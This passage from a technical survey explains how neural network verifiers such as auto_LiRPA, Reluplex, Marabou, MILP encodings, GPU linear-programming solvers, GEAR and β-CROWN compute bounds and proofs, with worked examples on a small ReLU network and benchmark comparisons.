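GPUPoly gets its speed from GPU code written specifically for fully connected, convolutional and residual layers, so a new type of layer needs new code. *Automatic Perturbation Analysis for Scalable Certified Robustness and Beyond* (Xu, Shi and colleagues, 2020) took a more general approach with auto_LiRPA, a library built on PyTorch, the widely used Python library for training neural networks. The user writes an ordinary PyTorch model, and auto_LiRPA derives the bounds from it, much as PyTorch derives gradients.

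The library treats the network as a graph of operations such as matrix products, additions and ReLUs. For each type of operation, it has a rule that turns coefficients on the operation's output into coefficients on its inputs, plus a constant. Back-substitution starts with an identity matrix at the node being bounded and applies these rules backwards through the graph. If two later operations use the same value, the library adds the coefficients from both. It keeps a count for each node so that it moves further back only after receiving all the coefficients for that node. The resulting bound is valid as long as each rule is valid. The procedure doesn't depend on the overall shape of the network, so it works for residual networks, recurrent networks and transformers.

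Much current research software builds on auto_LiRPA. *The Luna Bound Propagator for Formal Analysis of Neural Networks* (LeCates and Wu, 2026) notes that auto_LiRPA computes the bounds for both α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT, a verifier that combines bound propagation with SMT-style search.

Müller and colleagues objected that PyTorch's standard routines cannot exploit the zeros in convolutions, and reported that implementations using these routines ran out of memory at about 170,000 neurons. Their objection may no longer apply, because auto_LiRPA added a memory-efficient GPU implementation of linear bounds for convolutional layers on 31 October 2020, according to its change log, and has since added support for large ImageNet models.

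auto_LiRPA also offers cheaper ways to bound the hidden neurons. One is to use intervals for all of them and back-substitute only from the output. Another is to carry linear functions of the network's inputs forwards, layer by layer. This forward method needs one coefficient per input for each neuron. With 100,000 neurons and the 3,072 input values of a CIFAR-10 image, a matrix takes 1.2 GB instead of 40 GB, and with the five inputs of ACAS Xu it takes only 2 MB. The bounds are often looser, though. Xu and colleagues tested a transformer that classifies the sentiment of sentences, allowing one word to be replaced by a synonym. The forward method alone proved 60.6% of test sentences correct and robust, and adding a backward pass from the output raised this to 65.0%.

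Training with linear bounds needs even more memory, because the program has to bound a whole batch of images and keep intermediate results for the gradients. The coefficient matrix normally has a row for each class, which means 200 rows per image on the Tiny-ImageNet dataset. Xu and colleagues treat the training loss as the network's output and bound that one number directly, so each image needs only one row. On four GPUs with a batch of 100 images, ordinary training of a seven-layer convolutional network took 4.2 GB, interval training took 7.1 GB, and training with one-row linear bounds took 10.6 GB. Training with a row for each class ran out of memory.

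By default, every neuron being bounded has its own set of slopes (α values) for the layers before it, so the slopes can take up as much memory as the coefficient matrix. According to auto_LiRPA's *Bound Options*, all neurons in a layer can instead share one set, which saves memory on very large models but makes the bounds slightly looser.

auto_LiRPA's generality also makes it slower. LeCates and Wu wrote Luna, a C++ program that computes the same kinds of bounds, and compared the two on identical servers with 40 CPU cores per job. On the competition's CIFAR-100 networks, Luna was about three times as fast, averaging 45 seconds against auto_LiRPA's 137. It finished 170 of the 200 problems within the 300-second limit, while auto_LiRPA finished 100, and the bounds were almost equally tight. On a set of mostly small networks, Luna averaged 0.5 seconds and auto_LiRPA 5.1, with equal bounds. auto_LiRPA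 averaged at least 5 seconds on every benchmark, so most of its time on small networks is probably start-up. These results come from Luna's own developers and only cover CPUs.

GPU programs have such overheads too. *Veriphi* (2026) profiled a system built on auto_LiRPA over nearly seven hours of training and verification. GPU kernels, the programs that run on the GPU, took 26% of the time. PyTorch's handling of arrays took 19%, the library's own code 12%, and synchronisation between CPU and GPU 6%. If these shares are typical, a GPU twice as fast would shorten the run by only about 13%.

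### Spreading one network over several GPUs

The simplest way to use several GPUs is to give each one different images to verify, but that doesn't help when a network is too large for one GPU. To handle such networks, Vorobyov and Ilyushin took two methods used to train large models and adapted them for auto_LiRPA. All their experiments used two GPUs with 48 GB of memory each, and they measured memory use but not speed.

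Tensor parallelism splits the matrix products across GPUs. With two GPUs, each holds the weights for half of one layer's neurons and the matching half of the next layer's weights. Each GPU computes a partial result, and the GPUs add these together. On a network with one hidden layer of 262,144 neurons, this almost halved peak memory per GPU, from 26.8 GB to 13.5 GB.

The ReLUs between split layers need their own bounds, and computing these by exact back-substitution would require the GPUs to exchange data at every step. Vorobyov and Ilyushin used intervals instead, which made the bounds much looser in deeper networks, as described in the previous section. In a two-layer network, the bounds matched those from a single GPU up to rounding error. Vorobyov and Ilyushin think a scheme with more communication could recover most of the lost tightness, but they did not build one.

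The other method splits only the storage of the weights. Each GPU permanently keeps half of every weight matrix. Just before processing a layer, it collects the missing half from the other GPU, and it deletes that half afterwards. Both GPUs perform the same arithmetic as a single GPU would, so the bounds are bit-for-bit identical.

This saves less memory because the coefficient matrices stay whole. For d layers of h neurons each, with C coefficient matrices in memory at once, a single GPU must store about (d + C)·h² numbers. With P GPUs, each one stores about

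(d/P + 1 + C)·h²,

where the 1 stands for the layer that the GPU has temporarily put back together. For four layers and two GPUs, the formula predicts a saving of about 12 to 20%, depending on C. However many GPUs are added, the terms 1 + C remain.

In Vorobyov and Ilyushin's measurements, peak memory fell by 34 to 39% on networks with at least 4,096 neurons per layer, which is more than the formula allows. Splitting the weights cannot account for this, because all the weights in the four-layer network with 4,096 neurons per layer take less than 0.3 GB, yet its peak memory fell by 1.3 GB, from 3.8 to 2.5 GB. They attribute the difference to extra buffers and fragmented memory in the single-GPU version. If they are right, better memory management might achieve much of the saving on one GPU.

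Once the verifier starts to search, splitting the weights across GPUs no longer saves memory. A GPU verifier bounds thousands of subproblems at once, and each has its own slopes. On a six-layer MNIST network with 1.5 MB of weights, the slopes took about 1.5 GB for a batch of 4,096 subproblems. Peak memory was 1,537 MB on one GPU and 1,541 MB on each of two, because exchanging weights also uses some memory. Comparing this batch with one of 512 suggests that each subproblem takes about 0.37 MB, a quarter as much as the entire network. At that rate, a GPU with 24 GB could hold around 65,000 subproblems. The slopes also use the most memory on a larger CIFAR-100 network, taking more than 4 GB compared with 95 MB for the weights. Vorobyov and Ilyushin conclude that multi-GPU verifiers should split the slopes next.

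In Vorobyov and Ilyushin's early runs, the two-GPU version's apparent 27-fold advantage was an artefact of the two versions doing different amounts of work. The single-GPU version automatically enlarged its batches and discarded some subproblems during optimisation, while the two-GPU version had these features switched off to keep the GPUs synchronised. When they made both versions follow the same procedure, each processed exactly 49,888 subproblems in ten rounds, and the advantage disappeared. Other comparisons between verifiers can go wrong in the same way, because batch size and pruning often change along with the hardware.

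### TPUs and other accelerators

Verifiers written in JAX, Google's library for array computation, could run on TPUs because JAX can compile the same program for CPUs, GPUs or TPUs. Google DeepMind's jax_verify library uses JAX to compute interval and linear bounds. Ladner and colleagues list two JAX verifiers among the entrants to VNN-COMP 2026. Bright, from the University of Kent, combines linear bounds with branch and bound and came seventh of thirteen. Agate, an early-stage tool by David Shriver, uses intervals and splits the input region. It came last, partly because a late bug made its counterexamples invalid. Both ran on the machine with an NVIDIA A10G GPU, so their results don't show how well they would run on TPUs.

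The competition offered neither FPGAs (chips whose circuits the user can reconfigure) nor TPUs, and there are few, if any, public timings of linear bound propagation on either. TPUs are a plausible choice because they are built for the large matrix products that make up back-substitution, but GPU speedups may not carry over.

JAX compiles programs for arrays of fixed size, which is likely an obstacle to a TPU version. Agate, for example, could not handle operations whose output size depends on the input. GPUPoly's removal of finished rows is such an operation, because the number of rows that will remain isn't known in advance. A TPU version would probably have to pad the arrays with unused rows or recompile for each new size, and either would use up some of the time saved by stopping early.

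## Why do SMT and mixed-integer solvers stay mostly on CPUs?

Bound propagation is a sequence of matrix products that is mostly known in advance. In an exact solver, by contrast, each step depends on the result of the last, and the data change size and layout along the way. SMT and mixed-integer solvers divide their time between solving linear programs and choosing which case to try next. GPUs have become much better at solving linear programs since 2023, but the search over cases still suits a CPU.

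### Reluplex, step by step

Reluplex extends the simplex method, the classic algorithm for linear programs. It gives each ReLU two variables, one for the neuron's input and one for its output, and at first ignores the link between them. With a1 and a2 as the outputs of the two hidden neurons, the small network becomes

y1 = x1 + x2, y2 = x1 − x2, z = a1 + a2,

where x1 and x2 lie between −1 and 1, y1 and y2 between −2 and 2, and a1 and a2 between 0 and 2. To prove z ≤ 2.5, the solver looks for a counterexample, so it adds the constraint z ≥ 2.5. (A true counterexample needs z > 2.5, but the difference doesn't matter here.)

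The three equations form the simplex tableau. The variables on the left, called basic, follow from those on the right, which the solver can set freely. A pivot rearranges one equation so that a basic variable and a free one swap roles. The solver keeps a value for every variable, always satisfying the equations, and repairs the other constraints one at a time. A run could begin like this:

1. Every variable starts at 0, so z breaks its lower bound. The solver pivots and raises z to 2.5 by setting a1 to 2, its limit, and a2 to 0.5. All equations and bounds now hold.
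2. The solver checks the ReLUs. Neuron 1 has input 0 and output 2, which is wrong. Raising y1 to 2 takes two more pivots and moves the inputs to x1 = x2 = 1. Neuron 1 is now right, but neuron 2 has input 0 and output 0.5.
3. To correct neuron 2, the solver raises y2 to 0.5. Since x1 is already at its limit, x2 has to fall to 0.5, and y1 falls to 1.5. Neuron 1 still has output 2, so it is wrong again.

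When no counterexample exists, Reluplex's repairs can never succeed. After a set number of failed attempts on one neuron, it splits the problem into two cases, one with the neuron active and one with it inactive.

If neuron 1 is inactive, a1 = 0 and z = a2, which cannot exceed 2, so this case contains no counterexample. If neuron 1 is active, a1 = y1, but the linear constraints still have a solution, for example x1 = 1, x2 = −0.5 and a2 = 2, so the solver also splits neuron 2. If both neurons are active, z = 2·x1 ≤ 2, and if only neuron 1 is active, z = a1 ≤ 2. No case contains a counterexample, which proves the property. The search needed only three cases for the four triangles because the first case covers both the bottom and the left triangle.

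Reluplex also uses the tableau's equations to tighten the variables' bounds as it goes. Sometimes a tighter bound shows that a neuron is stable, so the solver never has to split it.

### Learning from contradictions

SMT solvers organise this search with DPLL(T), where T stands for a theory, here linear arithmetic. The solver decides the state of one ReLU, propagates the consequences, and checks the resulting linear constraints with simplex. If the constraints contradict each other, the solver identifies the decisions responsible and records a learned clause, which is a rule that forbids that combination.

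Suppose the solver decides that neuron 1 is active and then that neuron 2 is inactive. The contradiction follows from z = a1 + a2, a2 = 0 and a1 ≤ 2, and doesn't depend on the decision about neuron 1, so the solver learns that neuron 2 must be active in any counterexample. It returns to the start of the search with this clause and skips the left triangle. In a network with 300 unstable neurons, a clause that rules out one combination of states for three of them removes an eighth of all cases.

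Reluplex used a limited form of conflict analysis. If a contradiction came from the fifth of eight nested splits, the solver could undo the last three at once, because they hadn't contributed to the contradiction.

Its successor, Marabou, takes the same approach. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (Elboher, Isac and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a combination of SMT solving and linear programming that handles ReLUs by case splits and relaxation. Marabou 2.0 (2024) brought together several improvements. It tightens the neurons' bounds by propagation before it searches. It can minimise the total violation across all the ReLUs, which avoids the back-and-forth of repairing one neuron at a time. It also supports smooth activation functions such as the sigmoid and can write out proof certificates for another program to check.

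### The mixed-integer encoding

A MILP solver needs no special rule for ReLUs. Take an unstable neuron with input y between l and u and output a. Four inequalities and one variable δ, which must be 0 or 1, describe it exactly:

a ≥ 0, a ≥ y, a ≤ uδ, a ≤ y − l(1 − δ).

For both hidden neurons in the small network, l = −2 and u = 2, so the last two inequalities become

a ≤ 2δ and a ≤ y + 2(1 − δ).

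If δ = 1, the inequalities a ≥ y and a ≤ y force a = y, so a ≥ 0 implies y ≥ 0. If δ = 0, the constraints force a = 0 and y ≤ 0.

The solver starts by letting δ take any value from 0 to 1, which turns the problem into an ordinary linear program. The output a can then rise to the smaller of 2δ and y + 2 − 2δ. The best choice makes the two equal, at δ = (y + 2)/4, and gives

a ≤ y/2 + 1.

This is the upper line that linear bound propagation uses, so the linear program gives the same bound, z ≤ 3, reached for example at x1 = 1 and x2 = 0 with both δ at 3/4. In deeper networks, the linear program is often tighter than a single pass of bound propagation because it can use both lower lines of every ReLU at once.

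The MILP solver then branches on a fractional δ. Setting δ1 = 0 lowers the bound to 2, which settles that branch. Setting δ1 = 1 leaves the bound at 3, so the solver also has to branch on δ2, and both resulting problems have a maximum of 2.

The encoding depends on tight bounds l and u. If the only known bounds on y1 and y2 were −4 and 4, the upper line would be y/2 + 2, and the first linear program would give z ≤ 5. MILP verifiers therefore usually run some form of bound propagation before building the encoding.

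### What resists a GPU

The simplex method moves from corner to corner of the region that the constraints allow. Each move, called a pivot, depends on the values at the current corner, so the solver can't start a pivot until it has finished the previous one. A single pivot contains some parallel work, but on a small network it is too little to use a GPU fully.

The matrices are also hard to handle on a GPU. A modern simplex solver keeps a factorisation of a sparse matrix (one that is mostly zeros) instead of storing the whole tableau. It updates the factorisation after each pivot and occasionally recomputes it. The positions of the nonzero entries change as the basic variables change, so the solver can't lay out the data once and reuse that layout.

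Barrier methods, the main alternative to simplex, take fewer but more computationally demanding steps, each of which factorises a sparse matrix. Lu and Yang (2025), in *An Overview of GPU-based First-Order Methods for Linear Programming and Extensions*, timed the underlying operations on 383 linear programs taken from MIPLIB, a public library of mixed-integer problems. The GPU speedup for multiplying a sparse matrix by a vector grew with problem size, exceeding 100 times on some of the largest problems. The speedup for Cholesky factorisation, which barrier methods rely on, was smaller and varied with the pattern of nonzeros. LDL, a related factorisation, showed little or no speedup on average.

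Factorisation also uses far more memory than matrix-vector products. On problems with a typical size of 4.9 MB, a matrix-vector product needed about 1 MB of extra GPU memory, while Cholesky factorisation needed 481 MB. Barrier solvers also spend a good part of their running time on sequential work, such as choosing the length of each step, which even a very fast factorisation would not shorten.

The search over cases also creates subproblems that can need very different numbers of pivots, even for the same network. A GPU that ran one subproblem on each lane would therefore leave many lanes idle.

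Learned clauses also fit GPUs poorly. Each one lists a few neurons from anywhere in the network, and the solver must look up the relevant clauses after every decision, which produces short, scattered memory reads. Clauses are most useful when every part of the search shares them, so thousands of GPU threads would have to read and extend the same irregular list while they run.

### Sharing the search among CPU cores

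A CPU avoids most of these problems because each core can run its own program on its own subproblem. Marabou's split-and-conquer mode divides the problem, either by splitting the input region or by fixing some ReLUs, and gives the pieces to different cores with a time limit. If a piece runs out of time, Marabou divides it further and gives the new pieces a longer limit, so hard pieces get more cores while easy ones finish quickly.

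MILP solvers such as Gurobi work on one search tree. Each thread takes a different open subproblem, and the threads share the best solution found so far.

Extra cores give a limited speed-up. The solver has to simplify the problem and solve the first linear program before it has a search tree to divide among the cores. If that takes 10% of the single-core running time and the rest divides perfectly, 64 cores make the solver less than nine times as fast. In practice the rest doesn't divide perfectly, because some subproblems are much harder than others and independent workers repeat each other's failed searches unless they exchange learned clauses.

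More threads can slow a solver down. Lu and Yang tested Google's C++ version of PDLP, a linear programming solver discussed below, on the same 383 problems at moderate accuracy. The mean time was 44 seconds with one thread, 35 with four and 127 with sixteen. This shows how badly some solver code scales on a CPU, but it isn't direct evidence about verifiers, because PDLP doesn't search a tree.

### Linear programming on a GPU

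Exact solvers spend much of their time on linear programs, so a fast GPU method for solving these would remove part of the obstacle to moving the solvers off CPUs. The main candidate, PDLP, uses the primal-dual hybrid gradient method (PDHG), which replaces pivots and factorisations with matrix-vector products.

Take the problem of minimising c·x subject to Ax = b and x ≥ 0. PDHG keeps a second vector y with one entry per constraint, which acts as a price for violating it. Each round computes

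x_new = max(0, x + η(Aᵀy − c)),

y_new = y + σ(b − A(2·x_new − x)),

where η and σ are step sizes. The first line lowers the cost, given the current prices. The second adjusts the prices of constraints that x does not yet satisfy. The expression 2·x_new − x looks slightly ahead of the new point. Lu and Yang show that without it, the values can spiral away from the solution even in a problem with one variable and one constraint.

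Each round of PDHG takes two matrix-vector products and some simple arithmetic, which suits a GPU well. But PDHG approaches the solution gradually, and high accuracy can take many rounds.

Adapting PDLP to a GPU also meant changing the algorithm. In *cuPDLPx* (2025), Lu, Peng and Yang replaced a search for the best step size with a fixed formula, partly because the search was sequential. This and other changes made their solver 2.5 to 5 times as fast on the MIPLIB problems as cuPDLP, the first GPU version. They attribute only about 20% to rewriting the program in C.

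How GPU solvers compare with CPU solvers depends heavily on the required accuracy and on preprocessing. In Lu and Yang's tests, GPU solvers did well at a tolerance of 10⁻⁴ but fell behind at 10⁻⁸. With Gurobi's own preprocessing switched on, its barrier method solved all 383 problems at 10⁻⁸ in a mean time of 5 seconds. The faster of two GPU solvers solved 370, with a mean time of 18 seconds.

Newer results look better for GPUs. In *H-PDLP*, Lu and Tang (2026) ran their own GPU solver, cuPDLPx and several CPU solvers on the same collection. The table gives results with no preprocessing and with a common preprocessing step. An unsolved problem counts as taking the full time limit.

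| Solver | Hardware | Solved, no preprocessing | Mean time | Solved, with preprocessing | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H-PDLP, tolerance 10⁻⁴ | GPU | 383 | 1.9 s | 383 | 1.1 s |
| H-PDLP, tolerance 10⁻⁸ | GPU | 379 | 5.6 s | 382 | 4.0 s |
| cuPDLPx, tolerance 10⁻⁸ | GPU | 376 | 6.3 s | 381 | 3.6 s |
| MOSEK, interior point | CPU | 382 | 10.1 s | 382 | 7.9 s |
| Gurobi, barrier | CPU | 361 | 13.8 s | 368 | 8.8 s |
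| Gurobi, dual simplex | CPU | 366 | 16.4 s | 369 | 13.0 s |

Even at 10⁻⁸, both GPU solvers have lower mean times than every CPU solver in the comparison, but the setup favours them. Lu and Tang replaced each solver's own preprocessing with a common method that comes from work on GPU solvers. Gurobi's own preprocessing had made its barrier method more than three times as fast in the earlier tests. The solvers also stop by different rules, so equal tolerances don't guarantee equal accuracy, and the GPU was an NVIDIA H100, a top-end data-centre model, while the CPU solvers had 16 cores. Lu and Tang say that they did not set out to show that their solver is superior. It is no longer safe to say that GPU solvers are slower at high accuracy, but tightening the tolerance still slows them more than it slows CPU solvers, and it roughly triples H-PDLP's mean time.

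Some verification problems are also smaller than these benchmarks. The collection leaves out problems with fewer than 100,000 nonzero entries, because factorising them takes little compute. The weights of an ACAS Xu network contribute only about 13,000 entries, while those of a network with six layers of 500 neurons contribute more than a million. GPU solvers are therefore better suited to the larger network.

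A verifier also has to solve thousands of closely related linear programs. After a split, only one or two bounds change, so simplex can restart from the previous answer and often finish in a few pivots. A GPU solver would do better to solve many of the programs together. MPAX, a version of PDLP written in JAX, supports this. Prasad and Sharma (2026), in *Parameter Tuning with Generalization Guarantees for GPU-Accelerated Linear Programming*, found that PDLP's settings can change its speed dramatically and that the best settings vary greatly between families of problems. Tuning PDLP for the related programs from one network might therefore help, but nobody seems to have tried it.

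Verifiers also need a linear programming solver that reliably detects infeasible problems, because a search for counterexamples rules out a case when its constraints have no solution. Lu and Tang designed H-PDLP for this. At the strict setting and without preprocessing, it detected 326 of 334 infeasible or unbounded problems, most from branch-and-bound searches. Gurobi's dual simplex detected 332 in about the same mean time. At the looser tolerance, H-PDLP wrongly reported 41 of the problems as solved.

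A verifier that accepts an infeasible problem as solved wastes time but cannot produce a false proof, because the case stays open. Treating a solvable problem as infeasible can produce one. Of the 383 problems that have solutions, SCS, another solver in the comparison, misclassified 18 as infeasible, Google's PDLP misclassified two, and H-PDLP misclassified none.

### Why an approximate solution can still be a proof

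Even a rough solution to a linear program can supply the valid bound that a proof needs. The small network shows why. Its linear program maximises a1 + a2 subject to a1 ≤ y1/2 + 1 and a2 ≤ y2/2 + 1. Pick any number λ ≥ 0. At every allowed point, y1/2 + 1 − a1 and y2/2 + 1 − a2 are at least zero, so adding λ times each can only raise the total:

z ≤ a1 + a2 + λ(y1/2 + 1 − a1) + λ(y2/2 + 1 − a2) = (1 − λ)(a1 + a2) + λ(x1 + 2).

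The right-hand side is easy to maximise, because each variable can be set to whichever end of its range makes the expression larger. For λ between 0 and 1, the maximum is 4(1 − λ) + 3λ = 4 − λ. This equals the interval bound of 4 at λ = 0 and the linear program's exact answer of 3 at λ = 1. A solver that stopped early at λ = 0.9 would give a bound of 3.1, which is slightly loose but still valid.

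The multiplier λ is a dual variable, like y in PDHG. Every variable in a verification problem has a finite range, so any nonnegative multipliers give a valid bound. An approximate solution for the original variables does not guarantee a valid bound. For example, a point with z = 2.99 would not show that the maximum is below 3.

GPU solvers' weakness at high accuracy matters less for verification than for most uses of linear programming, because approximate multipliers can prove a property that holds with some margin. Rounding errors need separate treatment, and proving z ≤ 2.5 still requires a split.

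### GEAR

*GEAR* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to general nonlinear programs, which are problems of minimizing a function subject to constraints that may contain products, logarithms or sines. It represents the objective and all the constraints as outputs of one graph of operations, much like a neural network with several outputs. It then uses linear bound propagation to compute a linear lower bound for each output on each box of inputs.

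Bounding the objective alone can give a bound that is too low. For example, the minimum of x between 0 and 1, subject to x ≥ ½, is ½, but any box that contains 0 has an objective bound of 0, however many times the solver splits. GEAR adds the constraint to the objective with a multiplier λ. With λ = 1, the combined function is x + (½ − x) = ½ everywhere in the box, which gives the right bound.

The solver processes many boxes at once on the GPU. For each box, it improves the multipliers with a fixed number of gradient steps, also tries multipliers from PDHG, and keeps the best bound. If some combination of constraints is positive everywhere in a box, the box contains no solution, so the solver discards it. A separate gradient search looks for good feasible points, because the solver can discard any other box only once it has a solution that the box cannot beat.

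Zhou and colleagues tested GEAR on 505 problems with continuous variables, allowing 180 seconds for each. It solved 421, compared with 401 for Gurobi and 364 for SCIP, an open-source solver. GEAR solved 38 problems that Gurobi missed, and Gurobi solved 18 that GEAR missed. None of the six rival global solvers could solve 16 of the problems that GEAR solved.

GEAR's advantage appears only on some problems. On those that both GEAR and a given rival solved, the fastest global solver typically took less than a tenth of a second, while GEAR took 4 to 29 seconds, some of it start-up time. GEAR solved more problems in total than Gurobi only when the time limit exceeded 35 seconds, and it solved none with more than 1,000 variables. Rival solvers did better on large structured problems such as water networks, because they solve a full linear program for each box and add further constraints to tighten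 it. GEAR computes a looser bound for each box, but GEAR can process many boxes together.

The results also don't isolate the effect of the GPU. GEAR used the CPU as well, including for some linear programs that test whether constraints contradict each other, while its rivals had only the CPU. Zhou and colleagues started from a basic verification pipeline, which solved no problems, and added components in turn. Preprocessing and CPU-based components raised the number solved to 219, and the constraint-aware bounds later added 97. GEAR solved 293 of its 421 problems without splitting a box. Its success therefore supports the use of propagated bounds outside verification, but gives less evidence about large-scale GPU search.

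### What an exact solver costs and what it buys

Exact solvers have lower throughput than GPU verifiers. A 64-core machine works on about 64 subproblems at a time, while a GPU verifier can bound thousands in one batch. Larger networks make each linear program slower to solve and usually add unstable neurons.

Exact solvers are also too slow to use during training. Suppose a training run passes over 50,000 images 100 times and needs one bound per image each time. At one second per bound, computing the bounds would take 58 days on a single core. Training also needs gradients of the bounds with respect to the network's weights, which bound propagation supplies directly.

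In return, an exact solver can settle a case completely. Once every ReLU is fixed as active or inactive, the network is linear, and a linear program can minimize its output subject to the conditions that define the case. In the right-hand triangle of the small network, z = 2·x1, and the conditions are y1 ≥ 0 and y2 ≥ 0. Since 2·x1 = y1 + y2, the linear program finds the true minimum of 0. Plain bound propagation ignores these conditions and bounds z over the whole input square, which gives only z ≥ −2. It can therefore fail to settle a case even when no ReLU is left to split.

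SMT solvers also accept properties with more complex logic. A user can combine conditions on inputs and outputs with "and", "or" and "not", or connect two copies of a network to check fairness. Bound-propagation tools can handle many such properties, but often need extra layers or several runs.

Conflict learning is harder to replace. A GPU verifier that bounds 1,000 subproblems together may fail on all of them for the same reason, whereas an SMT solver could find that reason once and skip the rest. Hybrid tools such as NeuralSAT aim to combine conflict learning with batched bounding on GPUs.

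## How do GPU verifiers get exact answers?

Bound propagation often leaves a property undecided, so GPU verifiers combine it with branch and bound. Exact solvers on CPUs usually solve a linear program for each subproblem. A GPU verifier instead uses bounds that are faster to compute, and it computes them for hundreds or thousands of subproblems at once. Much of the progress since 2020 has come from computing these bounds with information that only exact solvers used before.

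### Branch and bound on the small network

In the small network, linear bounds give z ≤ 3, and the goal is to prove z ≤ 2.5. The verifier picks an unstable neuron, say neuron 1, and splits the problem into two subproblems, one with the neuron inactive and one with it active. Neither subproblem needs a relaxation for that neuron.

If neuron 1 is inactive, it outputs 0 and only neuron 2 needs its upper line:

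z ≤ y2/2 + 1 = (x1 − x2)/2 + 1 ≤ 2.

This is below 2.5, so the subproblem is closed. If neuron 1 is active, it outputs y1, and

z ≤ y1 + y2/2 + 1 = 1.5·x1 + 0.5·x2 + 1 ≤ 3.

The bound hasn't improved, so the verifier splits this subproblem again, on neuron 2.

| Node | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Bound on z | Largest value | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | unstable | unstable | x1 + 2 | 3 | split |
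| 2 | inactive | unstable | (x1 − x2)/2 + 1 | 2 | closed |
| 3 | active | unstable | 1.5·x1 + 0.5·x2 + 1 | 3 | split |
| 4 | active | inactive | x1 + x2 | 2 | closed |
| 5 | active | active | 2·x1 | 2 | closed |

Five nodes prove the property. To fix a neuron, the verifier only has to overwrite one end of its interval. Setting l to 0 makes the slope formula from the section on bound propagation return 1, and setting u to 0 makes it return 0. Every subproblem therefore goes through the same arithmetic with the same weights, and the verifier can stack many of them. One round of the search has four steps:

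1. Take up to n open subproblems from a list.
2. Choose an unstable neuron in each and split on it, which gives 2n new subproblems.
3. Bound all of them in one batch on the GPU.
4. Discard those whose bounds prove the property, and return the rest to the list.

A verifier can also split the input box. Halving the range of x1 gives bounds of 1.33 on the left half and 2.67 on the right. Halving the right half again gives 1.8 and 2.4, so this search also takes five nodes. The computation needed for input splitting grows exponentially with the number of inputs. Verifiers therefore mostly split inputs for networks with few of them, such as the five-input ACAS Xu networks, and split on ReLUs for image classifiers.

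### Cheap bounds with a linear program in reserve

In *Fast and Complete*, Xu and colleagues replaced most of the linear programs in branch and bound with linear bounds computed on a GPU. They split 200 or 400 subproblems at a time and improved each bound with up to ten gradient steps on the slopes α.

Plain bound propagation can't fully replace linear programs, because it uses the output of a fixed neuron but ignores the condition that goes with it. For example, suppose a network has one input x between −1 and 1 and two hidden neurons that both receive x. Its output is f = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x), which is always 0, so f ≥ 0 holds. Splitting both neurons gives four cases. In two of them the neurons have the same state, and the lower bound is 0. In the other two, one neuron is active and the other inactive, which is impossible because they receive the same number. Bound propagation doesn't detect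 this contradiction, so it computes f = x or f = −x over the whole range and returns a lower bound of −1. No neuron is left to split, so the search can never finish, and the verifier is incomplete.

A linear program includes the conditions, so it can recognise such a case as impossible. Xu and colleagues proved that the search becomes complete again if a linear program checks every impossible case in which no neuron is left to split. Their verifier started using linear programs once 12,000 subproblems were open. When a linear program closed a subproblem, the verifier tried its parent next, since closing the parent removes all its descendants.

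Xu and colleagues also tested which part of the method mattered by comparing it with BaBSR, an earlier verifier that solved a linear program for each subproblem on a CPU. The table gives mean times for three sets of problems on CIFAR-10 networks, with a limit of one hour per problem.

| Version | Base network, easy | Base network, hard | Deep network |
|---|---|---|---|
| BaBSR | 522 s | 2,875 s | 2,855 s |
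| Batches, without optimised slopes | 587 s | 3,014 s | 2,999 s |
| Optimised slopes, one split at a time | 94 s | 1,384 s | 287 s |
| Optimised slopes and batches | 12 s | 634 s | 82 s |

Batching alone was slightly slower than the CPU baseline, because the bounds were too loose to close many subproblems. Once the slopes were optimised, batching made the search two to eight times as fast. The new bounds also helped without a GPU, making the method much faster than BaBSR on a single CPU core. However, eight cores without a GPU were far slower than one core with a GPU.

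### Split conditions as multipliers

β-CROWN, which Wang and colleagues published in 2021, puts the ignored conditions back into the bounds. It uses the multipliers that the previous section applied to linear programs. In the right-hand triangle of the small network, where z = y1 + y2 = 2·x1, plain bound propagation gave −2 instead of the true minimum of 0. Both y1 and y2 are at least 0 there, so for any β ≥ 0, subtracting β·y1 and β·y2 can only lower the value, and

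z ≥ y1 + y2 − β·y1 − β·y2 = 2(1 − β)·x1 ≥ −2·|1 − β|.

At β = 0 this is the old bound of −2, and at β = 1 it is the true minimum of 0.

In a deeper network, the verifier adds these terms during back-substitution. Let A be the row of coefficients on a layer's outputs, D a diagonal matrix of ReLU slopes, and W the layer's weights. The step back through the layer becomes

A_new = (A·D + βᵀS)·W.

S is a diagonal matrix with −1 for each neuron fixed as active, +1 for each neuron fixed as inactive, and 0 for the rest. When every β is 0, the method is ordinary CROWN. Splits add little computation because each one only adds one number to one coefficient.

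The verifier improves α and β together by gradient ascent. As with α alone, stopping early can't make a proof wrong. Wang and colleagues show that for fixed bounds on the hidden neurons, the best α and β give the same bound as a linear program with the split conditions.

The multipliers also deal with impossible cases. If the second neuron in Xu and colleagues' example instead receives x − 0.5, the first neuron cannot be inactive while the second is active, because that would need x ≤ 0 and x ≥ 0.5 at once. The output in this case would be f = 0.5 − x, for which plain bound propagation gives a bound of −0.5. Using the same multiplier β for both conditions adds β·x − β·(x − 0.5) = β/2, which raises the bound to (β − 1)/2. This is positive once β exceeds 1 and grows without limit as β increases. The gradient steps can therefore close an impossible case without a linear program, and branch and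 bound with β-CROWN is complete.

Wang and colleagues compared verifiers on 100 properties for each CIFAR-10 network. Times include timeouts, which count as 3,600 seconds.

| Method | Base: time | Subproblems | Timeouts | Deep: time | Subproblems | Timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BaBSR | 2,368 s | 1,021 | 36% | 2,751 s | 401 | 39% |
| Fast and Complete | 695 s | 119,523 | 17% | 106 s | 2,455 | 1% |
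| β-CROWN | 118 s | 208,018 | 3% | 5.7 s | 41 | 0% |

On the Base network, BaBSR took about 2.3 seconds per subproblem, Fast and Complete about 6 milliseconds, and β-CROWN about 0.6 milliseconds. The GPU methods did better there because they processed far more subproblems. On the Deep network, β-CROWN's tighter bounds also made the search much smaller. The times for the two older methods come from their own developers, so differences in hardware affect the comparison.

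### Cutting planes from a CPU solver

MILP solvers could still quickly settle some problems on which the best GPU verifiers timed out. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *General Cutting Planes for Bound-Propagation-Based Neural Network Verification*, attributed this to the solvers' use of cutting planes. A cutting plane, or cut, is an extra linear constraint that excludes part of the relaxation but none of the network's true behaviours.

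The small network shows how powerful a cut can be. In its MILP encoding, each neuron has an output a and a variable δ, which is 1 if the neuron is active and 0 if not. Let s = δ1 + δ2 be the number of active neurons. Adding up the constraints a ≤ 2δ for both neurons gives

z ≤ 2s.

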